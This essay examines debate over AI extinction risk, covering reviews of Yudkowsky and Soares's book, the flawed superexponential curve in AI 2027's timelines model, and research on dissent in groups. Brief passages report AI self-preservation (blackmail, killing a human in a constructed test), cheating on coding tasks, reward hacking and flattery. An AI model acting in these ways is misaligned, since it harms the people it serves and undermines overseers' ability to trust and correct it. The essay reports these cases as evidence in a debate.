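Thorstad began a series of blog posts about the book, which is closer to the sustained attention Krueger wanted than a magazine review can be. His published doubts about power-seeking challenge the book more directly than his doubts about self-improvement, since an AI with strange preferences would not necessarily want to seize everything. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from someone who had not thought much about AI risk before and who ended up more worried but still unconvinced.

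Reviewers inside and outside the AI safety community disliked the parables and attacked the comparison with evolution. Among these reviews, only insiders discussed whether a near miss would lead people to shut AI down, or how far new alignment methods might help. Nielsen, a mixed case, praised the book but saw significant holes in its central argument. His main objection was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising. Only reviewers outside the mainstream of AI safety raised Hanson's objection about cultural change or charged that no evidence could count against the book's theory.

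### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made that charge at length in November 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a forecasting institute close to AI safety, and now run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They are a mixed case because they know the field well but have a commercial interest in the argument being wrong. They begin their critique by noting that their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

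Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real AI systems in the main chapter on misalignment in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. The reviewers ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, nothing people observe before the catastrophe could show that the theory is wrong.

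The book's online appendix lists some real misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, and several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed. Other examples include cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, and chatbots that flattered users or reinforced their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

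Their reply has a similar weakness to the one they complain about. A language model learns from human writing, and almost any harm it could do has a human precedent, so it is hard to imagine misbehaviour that they would have to call alien. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that alienness was irrelevant, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

They also compare AI systems with a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly words are weak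 evidence of their motives.

The cookie example is persuasive because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems powerful enough to profit from betrayal. Ordinary use is therefore good evidence of how today's systems behave when they have little power, but weaker evidence of how later systems would behave if they had more power.

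Barnett and colleagues object to the evolution analogy because evolution shapes minds less precisely than gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Evolution acts only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain, where training has predictable results. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

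Barnett and colleagues also doubt that humanity gets only one try. No one can simply switch off Microsoft, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice and correct faults. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to dragons that, however slowly they grow, will roast their keepers once mature. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody has experience raising dragons. In 2022, Christiano made the same general point about learning from earlier failures.

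Finally, Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science, because its authors reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain their concepts through allegories, and offer a choice between solving alignment and extinction. The reviewers don't apply this label to every false belief, and would not call belief in a flat Earth theological. They think the most plausible AI risks are ones people can already observe on a small scale, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

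### Can tests replace critics?

If Barnett and colleagues are right, it hardly matters whether a critic is an insider or an outsider. A critic can show that one step doesn't follow from another, but nobody can refute or confirm a theory that fits every possible observation. The only way to make progress would be to find predictions that could fail and check them.

A commenter replied that many arguments for AI risk are logical, and that there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from very capable systems. When experimenters do produce such behaviour earlier, the commenter said, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The complaint is fair, but some insiders also discount evidence in advance. Harms thinks current AI systems already misbehave in revealing ways, but he wrote that even perfect behaviour would not have convinced him they were aligned, because human values are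 complex and fragile.

Harms's position makes more sense if failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose an AI with good motives passes a test 99 percent of the time, and one with hidden bad motives passes 95 percent of the time. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that an AI's motives are good should be only 51 percent confident after a pass, but should drop to 17 percent after a failure. Good behaviour on such a test is still evidence, though weak, as Harms says, and a better test would widen the gap between the two pass rates.

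Such experiments include Anthropic's constructed scenarios and *SchemeArena*, which varies the conditions under which AI agents might scheme. Insiders have also published predictions that could be proved wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary figures had raised this to about 75 percent. They had expected the best AI to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

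These results show that people who are very worried about AI will make forecasts that can embarrass them. But the results are about how fast AI is progressing. Barnett and colleagues want evidence that powerful AI systems would have dangerous motives, and a revenue figure can't provide it.

### The curve in AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then, in one of the two endings, kills everyone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team thought nobody had written a good scenario that followed events all the way through. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Some of them later wrote an article with Narayanan and Kapoor.

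AI 2027's timelines model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and sceptic who posts on insiders' forums, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after working through the code. The main fault was in a "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40 percent. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

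4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, whatever horizon it starts from. An AI that could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 36 doublings, or 44 months, to reach 15 minutes. It would then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the remaining month.

A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The simulation mixes several curves and draws many settings at random. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

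titotal found other problems too. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was already 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

### Why earlier readers missed it

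The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before publication, but most of them read the story rather than the timelines model. A member of the team later estimated that the model had received about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, and thought that almost none of the reviewers who received the model's write-up had looked at it. The team also asked a few professional forecasters to review the model, but mainly wanted their estimates of its settings. None of them raised titotal's criticisms.

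The presentation also hid the fault. The write-up described the curve in a sentence and gave no equation for it, so a reader had to derive the formula to see that it reached infinity. A graph that the AI 2027 authors shared widely did not come from the model, and Lifland later agreed that it was unrepresentative. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* reports that its author had used the simulation code earlier and distrusted the curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had not noticed how strange it was.

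Finding the fault took high-school algebra and no special knowledge of AI safety, so an insider could have done it. titotal was at first content to wait for the predictions to fail, and started checking only because the scenario kept spreading. Readers who already expected AI to advance very quickly had less reason to examine the model closely, because its answer looked plausible to them.

### What the authors changed

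Lifland had checked titotal's draft for factual errors, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They corrected their description of the model and dropped an argument about the delay between training and release, because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing a bug behind the poor backward projection moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

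The team kept the superexponential curve and decided they should have given it more weight. They argue that an infinite time horizon means only that an AI can do any task a person can, however long the person would need, and that if AI reaches that level, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also expect long tasks to depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need little extra skill to manage a two-thousand-year one.

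They answer the nanosecond problem by arguing that a less capable AI should also start with slower doublings. If the doubling time has to be 4.5 months when the AI reaches 15 minutes, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This removes the absurd result, but the forecast still depends heavily on how quickly the doubling times shrink, which the data barely constrain. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of tasks of various lengths, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one ranged from 0.93 down to 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the AI would reach an infinite horizon in 64 months at a ratio of 0.93, but in 15 months at 0.7. He chose 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly.

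By August 2026 the team preferred to base its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over superexponential growth.

### The forecast in late 2026

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came later, after METR's report on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the rate of AI progress there was about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times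 faster, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who had long argued for gradual change, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

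titotal may therefore have been right about the model while its headline date turns out roughly correct. The new forecast relies mainly on evidence that didn't exist in 2025, so it does nothing to repair the old curve. A bystander who took titotal's critique as a reason to distrust the model's calculations would have been well advised, but one who took it as proof that powerful AI was decades away would have read too much into it.

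The new forecast has critics as well. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings but thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute the next step, because they think the difficulty of collecting data in other fields would hold AI back. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

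## Who becomes a critic, and who leaves

titotal, who found the fault in the *AI 2027* timelines model, had tried a year earlier to explain why so few sceptics do that kind of work. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has an obvious reason to spend years on the subject, build organisations and prepare answers to the common objections. Someone who thinks it won't will probably find climate change, pandemics or poverty more urgent than other people's mistakes about AI. In 2024 titotal put the funding for AI safety at half a billion dollars, and knew of practically no organisation devoted to doubting the risk.

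titotal calls this difference a motivation gap, and illustrates it with Emily, a bright school leaver who reads the case for AI risk and then looks for the other side. The believers have careful articles, videos and a friendly local group. From the sceptics she finds mostly insults, mockery and pieces that barely discuss the argument, and the believers she meets have a rebuttal ready for each objection. She decides that the risk is high and goes into AI policy. titotal thinks she has mistaken the effort behind each side for evidence about which side is right.

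### Why the few sceptics write

Most people who reject the argument read an article or two and move on. Those who go further need a motive, and titotal thinks most of the available ones damage the work. People who believe that effective altruism does harm tend to write angrily, political opponents have a reason to leave out whatever helps the other side, and writers who want to make people laugh don't need to be fair. titotal admits to being partly motivated by annoyance at how prominent some effective altruists have become, but writes mainly because debunking is fun, especially debunking the claim that a superintelligence could derive general relativity from a blade of grass. Even so, titotal doubted that all this effort, which had earned nothing by April 2024, had been rational.

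Tenured academics are in a better position because a university pays them whatever they conclude. This may be one reason the calmest outside criticism has come from philosophers and computer scientists. But tenure doesn't guarantee grants or protect junior researchers, and some academics keep their distance from the field for other reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, a subject that overlaps with AI safety. She compares academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

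People who deny climate change are energetic and well funded, which seems to contradict titotal's account. titotal argues that fossil-fuel companies and party politics gave them motives that doubters of AI risk mostly lacked. In 2024, titotal predicted that companies would fund AI sceptics if regulation began to threaten profits. Barnett and colleagues attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the following year. They had a business to protect, though nobody needed to pay them to write the attack.

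One commenter objected that good work on either side comes from people who care about the truth, and that early writers on AI risk had often lost money and standing by writing about it. But those writers believed that everyone's life was at stake, so they had the motive that titotal says doubters lack. Another commenter suggested a more modest version of the claim that seems right: strong motivation is necessary for careful work but does not guarantee it.

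A motivation gap does not show which side is correct. People who worried about the ozone layer were more motivated than people who did not, and they were right. titotal suggests imagining how strong the sceptics' case would be if they also had a hundred full-time advocates, but this is hard to do. It is more practical to pay people with no stake in the question to study it, or to give good sceptical work extra attention. When titotal wrote, effective altruists seemed to be giving more attention to hostile criticism than to careful work. A hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar had drawn several replies, while Thorstad's careful paper on the singularity had received modest upvotes and a few comments. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini have since answered Thorstad at length.

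### Leaving or speaking up

Insiders who begin to doubt the argument already know the subject, so they could write the rebuttals that outsiders don't. They face a choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970. A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives them more reason to speak up.

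Speaking up is usually more tiring than leaving. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had treated speaking up as a burden that people try to minimise, until the American protests of 1970 reminded him that it can be deeply fulfilling. In the AI debate, warning the world about extinction can give someone's life a purpose, but few people would get the same satisfaction from telling their colleagues that the danger is exaggerated.

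People who leave quietly tell their colleagues very little. Levine points out in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that an organisation can count its departures without learning why people left or what would have kept them. He adds that managers are often glad to lose their most troublesome people. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* observed that many ideas in AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. An objection may therefore disappear when the person who holds it leaves.

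### How a group changes when nobody changes their mind

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Yudkowsky compared such departures to the way physicists cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that when a group suffers a shock, its more sceptical members leave first, and the group becomes more fanatical even if no individual does. The remaining members may then make one another more fanatical. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, noted that Russell Hardin had proposed the same mechanism before Yudkowsky.

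Suppose five colleagues put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. Anyone whose estimate is more than 25 points below the group's average feels out of place and leaves.

| Members' estimates (%) | Average (%) | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 30.4 | The member at 2 |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 | 37.5 | The member at 10 |
| 20, 40, 80 | 46.7 | The member at 20 |
| 40, 80 | 60 | Nobody |

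The average nearly doubles, although nobody has revised an estimate. The member at 20 percent started only about 10 points below the average and became the outlier because others left. Yudkowsky warned that once the old outliers have gone, "someone else will become the oddball," so he advised groups to wait well past the point where expelling a dissenter seems justified.

If people also leave when they are more than 25 points above the average, the members at 2 and 80 percent leave immediately and no one else does. The average falls from 30 to 23 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 78 points to 30. The three who remain might think the field was converging on the truth.

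Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. He began by claiming that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy, drawing on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly opened archives to show that the leader recanted and the group soon dissolved. He also cites studies finding that failed prophecies hurt recruitment among the Jehovah's Witnesses. Other scholars maintain that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly thinks these scholars have been misled, partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study. Yudkowsky's remaining examples are a report that Ayn Rand's followers hardened after a split, and his own memory of a mailing list that moved left when most of its libertarians departed.

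The table does not depend on any of these stories, only on the assumption that people with low estimates are the ones who leave. That assumption would need to be checked against evidence from AI safety. Yudkowsky also thought that a technical discussion has to exclude people who don't know the subject, so even a group that followed his advice would have to decide whether a dissenter was valuable or merely uninformed.

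### A critical paper in 2021

In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods researchers use to study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that the field's most influential approach included moral values without acknowledging them, and that the field needed more diverse views. They did not rebut the AI risk argument, and one reader noted that they suggested stopping development of artificial general intelligence as an option.

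In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the post that accompanied their paper, Cremer and Kemp said they had shown drafts to more than twenty reviewers and were publishing version 28. They said many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and helped to improve it, while others had accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Cremer and Kemp also reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They said several people had thanked them in private but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

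People on the funders' side replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism. A grant-maker whom others addressed as Nick wrote that he would not hold the paper against its authors in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, offered to consider paying for critiques.

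These assurances address a fear about funding that Cremer and Kemp had said might be unfounded. But scholars who expect funders to be offended may still discourage a critic, even if they are wrong about the funders. Cremer and Kemp did not name the people who had tried to stop them, so readers could not ask those people for their version of events.

A commenter called Rubi defended the critical reviewers. Rubi thought most of the hostility arose because the paper covered too much, asserted claims without arguing for them and ignored obvious replies. Rubi also thought funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Cremer and Kemp answered that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, and that they had wanted to list open questions rather than settle them. They also complained that reviewers had held their paper to a far higher standard than papers with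 more orthodox conclusions.

The reviewers may have objected to poor work, to an unwelcome conclusion, or to both. Another commenter thought funders would always find it hard to tell bad work from work they disagree with. Someone else suggested having more funders, so that offending one would matter less.

Cremer later recalled in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". It is hard to find out how many others gave up before publishing anything. When a researcher questioned whether fear was suppressing criticism, the people who had written another critique replied that there would be few examples of papers nobody had dared to publish. That is true, but there would also be few examples if fear were not suppressing criticism. An anonymous survey asking insiders what criticism they had withheld,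 and why, would be a better check.

### The doubter and the fatalist

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says they regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, then changed sides because of the work of the physicist David Deutsch. The writer argues that people can invent explanations that no existing data contain, while language models only remix what humans have written, so making the models larger will never produce a mind. The writer adds that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it.

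This person gave up the belief because of arguments, not pressure from colleagues, and went on to publish the reasons. The main objection is to an early step, the claim that present methods could lead to superhuman AI, which is where people would drop out according to Trammell's filter. Recent AI proofs in mathematics have weakened this objection. The point about forecasting holds up better, but it counts against confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster.

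Believers could also have answered that a system can be dangerous without being a person. Instead, commenters discussed at length whether an AI had helped write the post, which its writer readily admitted. One commenter said AI help puts readers off more than writers realise.

In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) argued that AI will almost certainly exterminate humanity and that the safety community won't listen to anyone who says so. According to funnyfranco, insiders can say that alignment is hard and that humanity might not survive, but they must leave room for hope because their jobs and funding depend on it. funnyfranco had written to dozens of people and organisations, and one respected figure replied without having read the main essay setting out the argument. That essay scored −13 on LessWrong and received no comments.

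David Thorstad, a sceptic about the risk rather than a representative of the safety community, explained why he had downvoted the complaint. He disliked the suspicion of academic rigour in it and thought the comparison with quantum physics was weak, since academics had developed that theory and accepted it after careful testing. funnyfranco replied that the complaint was about academics' habit of dismissing people from outside the accepted channels, not about rigour itself.

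The charge of exclusion is hard to reconcile with the prominence of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is nearly as bleak as funnyfranco's essay. funnyfranco also conceded that quick action might leave a slim chance of survival, which is close to their position. A simpler explanation is that people usually ignore long essays by strangers. funnyfranco had never belonged to the safety community, so this was not a case of a critic leaving it.

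Even so, a field that exists to reduce a danger probably does lose people who become certain that the danger isn't real and people who become certain that nothing can reduce it, since neither group has much reason to do safety research. These departures might narrow the range of opinion in the field while hardly changing its average estimate of the danger.

Departures can also make an organisation less worried without changing anyone's mind, when worried employees leave for organisations that share their concern. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "being increasingly marginalized", though he acknowledged that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and others who think the danger is overhyped would presumably see little loss in such people leaving.

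### What the counts leave out

Nobody appears to have counted how many people leave AI safety because they stop believing the argument. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) points out that the field measures applications, job placements and money raised, but knows much less about what happens to people afterwards. It cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59 percent reported burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, so the true figures may be lower.

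The reasons the post gives for leaving, such as bad management, a partner who can't move, or the lack of a suitable job, have little to do with doubt. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out because the moral stakes make it hard to stop working. If so, the most alarmed people may leave first, which would make the field calmer instead of more extreme.

There are better figures for effective altruism as a whole. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Benjamin Todd reviewed six estimates of how many people drop out. Of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, including only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. Todd guessed that friends and colleagues in the movement do most to keep people in it. A comparison of surveys from 2014 and 2018 suggested that about 40 percent of a much broader group had left within four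 years.

These figures don't show what the people who left believed. Todd did not try to judge their reasons, and he counted people as gone only if they had left both the community and the kinds of work it considers valuable, so someone who rejected the AI risk argument and went to work on malaria would have counted as staying.

Many people also leave without announcing it. Wildeford reports in *EA Survey 2018* that 1.7 percent of Giving What We Can members, who pledge part of their income to charity, left each year, while another 4.7 percent stopped answering messages. Those who stopped answering, whose reasons would be hardest to learn, therefore outnumbered the declared leavers by almost three to one.

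The figures limit how much departures could have shifted the average risk estimate. Suppose 100 people put the risk at 20 percent on average, and 14 of them leave, roughly the proportion in Todd's retreat sample. Even if all 14 had put it at 1 percent, the average among the rest would rise only to 23 percent. If 40 such people left, it would rise to 33 percent. Losses among committed members are probably too small to turn a moderate group into an extreme one within a few years. But 14 people could easily include every serious critic in a group of 100, so a field might lose most of its internal criticism while its average view barely changed.

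Todd described the survey needed to measure drop-out properly. Researchers would choose a sample in advance, record whatever might predict who leaves, and work hard to trace everyone five years later. To test whether doubters are more likely to leave, they would also have to ask at the start how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is and which premise they find weakest. People who left would need a way to explain why in confidence.

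Such a survey could separate the effect of departures from that of changes of mind. Suppose 100 people give an average estimate of 20 percent, and five years later the 80 who remain average 26 percent. If the 20 who left had averaged 5 percent at the start, the 80 who stayed must have averaged 23.75 percent. Departures would then account for 3.75 points of the 6-point increase, and changes of mind for the other 2.25. New recruits would need to be counted separately. Researchers can't make this calculation from a survey of current members, because it excludes the people who left.

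## What experiments show about sincere and assigned critics

A group that has lost its doubters can ask a member to argue their side. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered this a poor replacement for real opponents. He wrote that it is not enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, along with their refutations. People need to hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can. But Mill also approved of the Catholic Church's practice of hearing a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint. If an important truth had no real opponents, he advised people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate" could invent.

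Psychologists can test Mill's preference for sincere critics by giving groups the same objection, either from someone who believes it or from someone assigned to argue it. If only the words matter, both critics should be equally effective, and a conscientious insider could replace an outsider by writing out the outsider's case.

### The same words from a believer and an actor

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, began comparing sincere and assigned critics in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Her account appears in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All initially favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had written the messages in advance, so each participant saw two others agree with her. In some groups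 the remaining person argued for a large award and seemed to mean it. In others that person made identical arguments as a devil's advocate, at the experimenter's request. In a comparison condition nobody disagreed.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere critic had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held. If insiders summarise the sceptics' case as an exercise, their readers may likewise mainly practise defending what they already think.

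*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one condition, the accomplice appeared to give a personal opinion. In the others, everyone knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Some of these groups did not know the accomplice's real view, some knew that the accomplice privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that the accomplice believed the assigned arguments.

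Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the apparently spontaneous dissenter led them to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. An advocate who openly believed every argument did no better than one who believed none.

Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage properly with someone who is playing a role, because they can't persuade that person to change position. This explanation fits an advocate who disagrees with the assigned position, but one who agrees with it could change her mind like anyone else. The experimenter's request seems to have changed how people listened, perhaps by suggesting that the objections were an exercise. If so, a field that commissions criticism may lose part of the benefit of that criticism even when it finds a sincere critic.

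Both experiments measured how people thought, but neither could show whether they were right. There was no correct compensation figure, and nobody carried out the management solutions to see if they worked.

Nemeth thinks sincere dissent improves the majority's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. Her example is the Catholic Church, which by her account abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it invited testimony from Christopher Hitchens, an atheist writer who had called her a fraud. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he still made it examine the evidence better, but nobody knows what it would have done without him.

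### Whether groups reach the right answer

Researchers can tell whether dissent improves decisions only if the problem has a correct answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students in Munich to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each member of a three-person group saw only three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. Most students therefore preferred a worse candidate until the group pooled what it knew.

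| Situation before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54 percent. Members of one unanimous group compared their preferences, saw that they matched, and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Whether a group was split two to one or three ways made no difference to the result.

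The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is less certain than it appears in the table. If one more unanimous group had chosen the best candidate, the difference between the first two rows would not have been statistically significant. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In their experiment, 12 percent of the divided groups found the best answer, compared with 24 percent of the groups that agreed. The advantage of a member who is right is larger, but the researchers could not choose at random who would be right, so the students who saw through the misleading information may have been better at the task.

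People who study AI risk also hold different pieces of the relevant evidence. An economist may know how firms adopt new technology, and a programmer may know what is wrong with a forecasting model. If everyone already agrees, they have less reason to share what they know. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had enough information to identify that candidate. Nobody can promise AI researchers that someone already has the decisive facts.

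Outside a laboratory, people also have to decide what information to look for. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied this in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. Each group of three either agreed at the start or had one dissenter, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement countered this bias better than a devil's advocate did, and it seems to have worked largely by making the groups less confident. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), an earlier summary of the findings, reported that devil's advocates also reduced the bias, though by less. A similar bias in AI safety would affect which papers people read and which experiments they ran, so these results may be more relevant to the field than counts of ideas.

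In another experiment, the best results came from combining real disagreement with a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked three-person groups to divide money between two alternatives in several rounds. Groups often stick with a losing choice or put even more money into it. They did this less when their members had disagreed from the start and one member was also assigned to be devil's advocate. Perhaps the role ensured that the group heard doubts the majority would otherwise have ignored. People who have built their careers on one view of AI have some of the same reasons to persist, so it may help to schedule criticism as well as to include sincere critics.

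### The evidence for assigned critics

Older research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that the technique improves group decisions, but they warn that the improvement might come from the structure it adds to the discussion. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, Valacich and Schwenk also report that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict.

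These findings are compatible with most of the research on sincere dissent because they come from a different comparison. A devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be worse than a real opponent. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave each team member a different essential clue. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make the decisions harder to carry out. The researchers suspected that the benefit might shrink if the clues were harder to put together.

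The results also depend on who is in the group. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, while others used a structured debate between a plan and a counter-plan. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. However, devil's-advocate groups whose members tended to think about problems in simple terms made worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members participated less equally.

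According to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, assigned critics often fail to press their case because they lose nothing when the majority wins. The extract recommends giving roles to experts who know different things, so that they have something real to disagree about.

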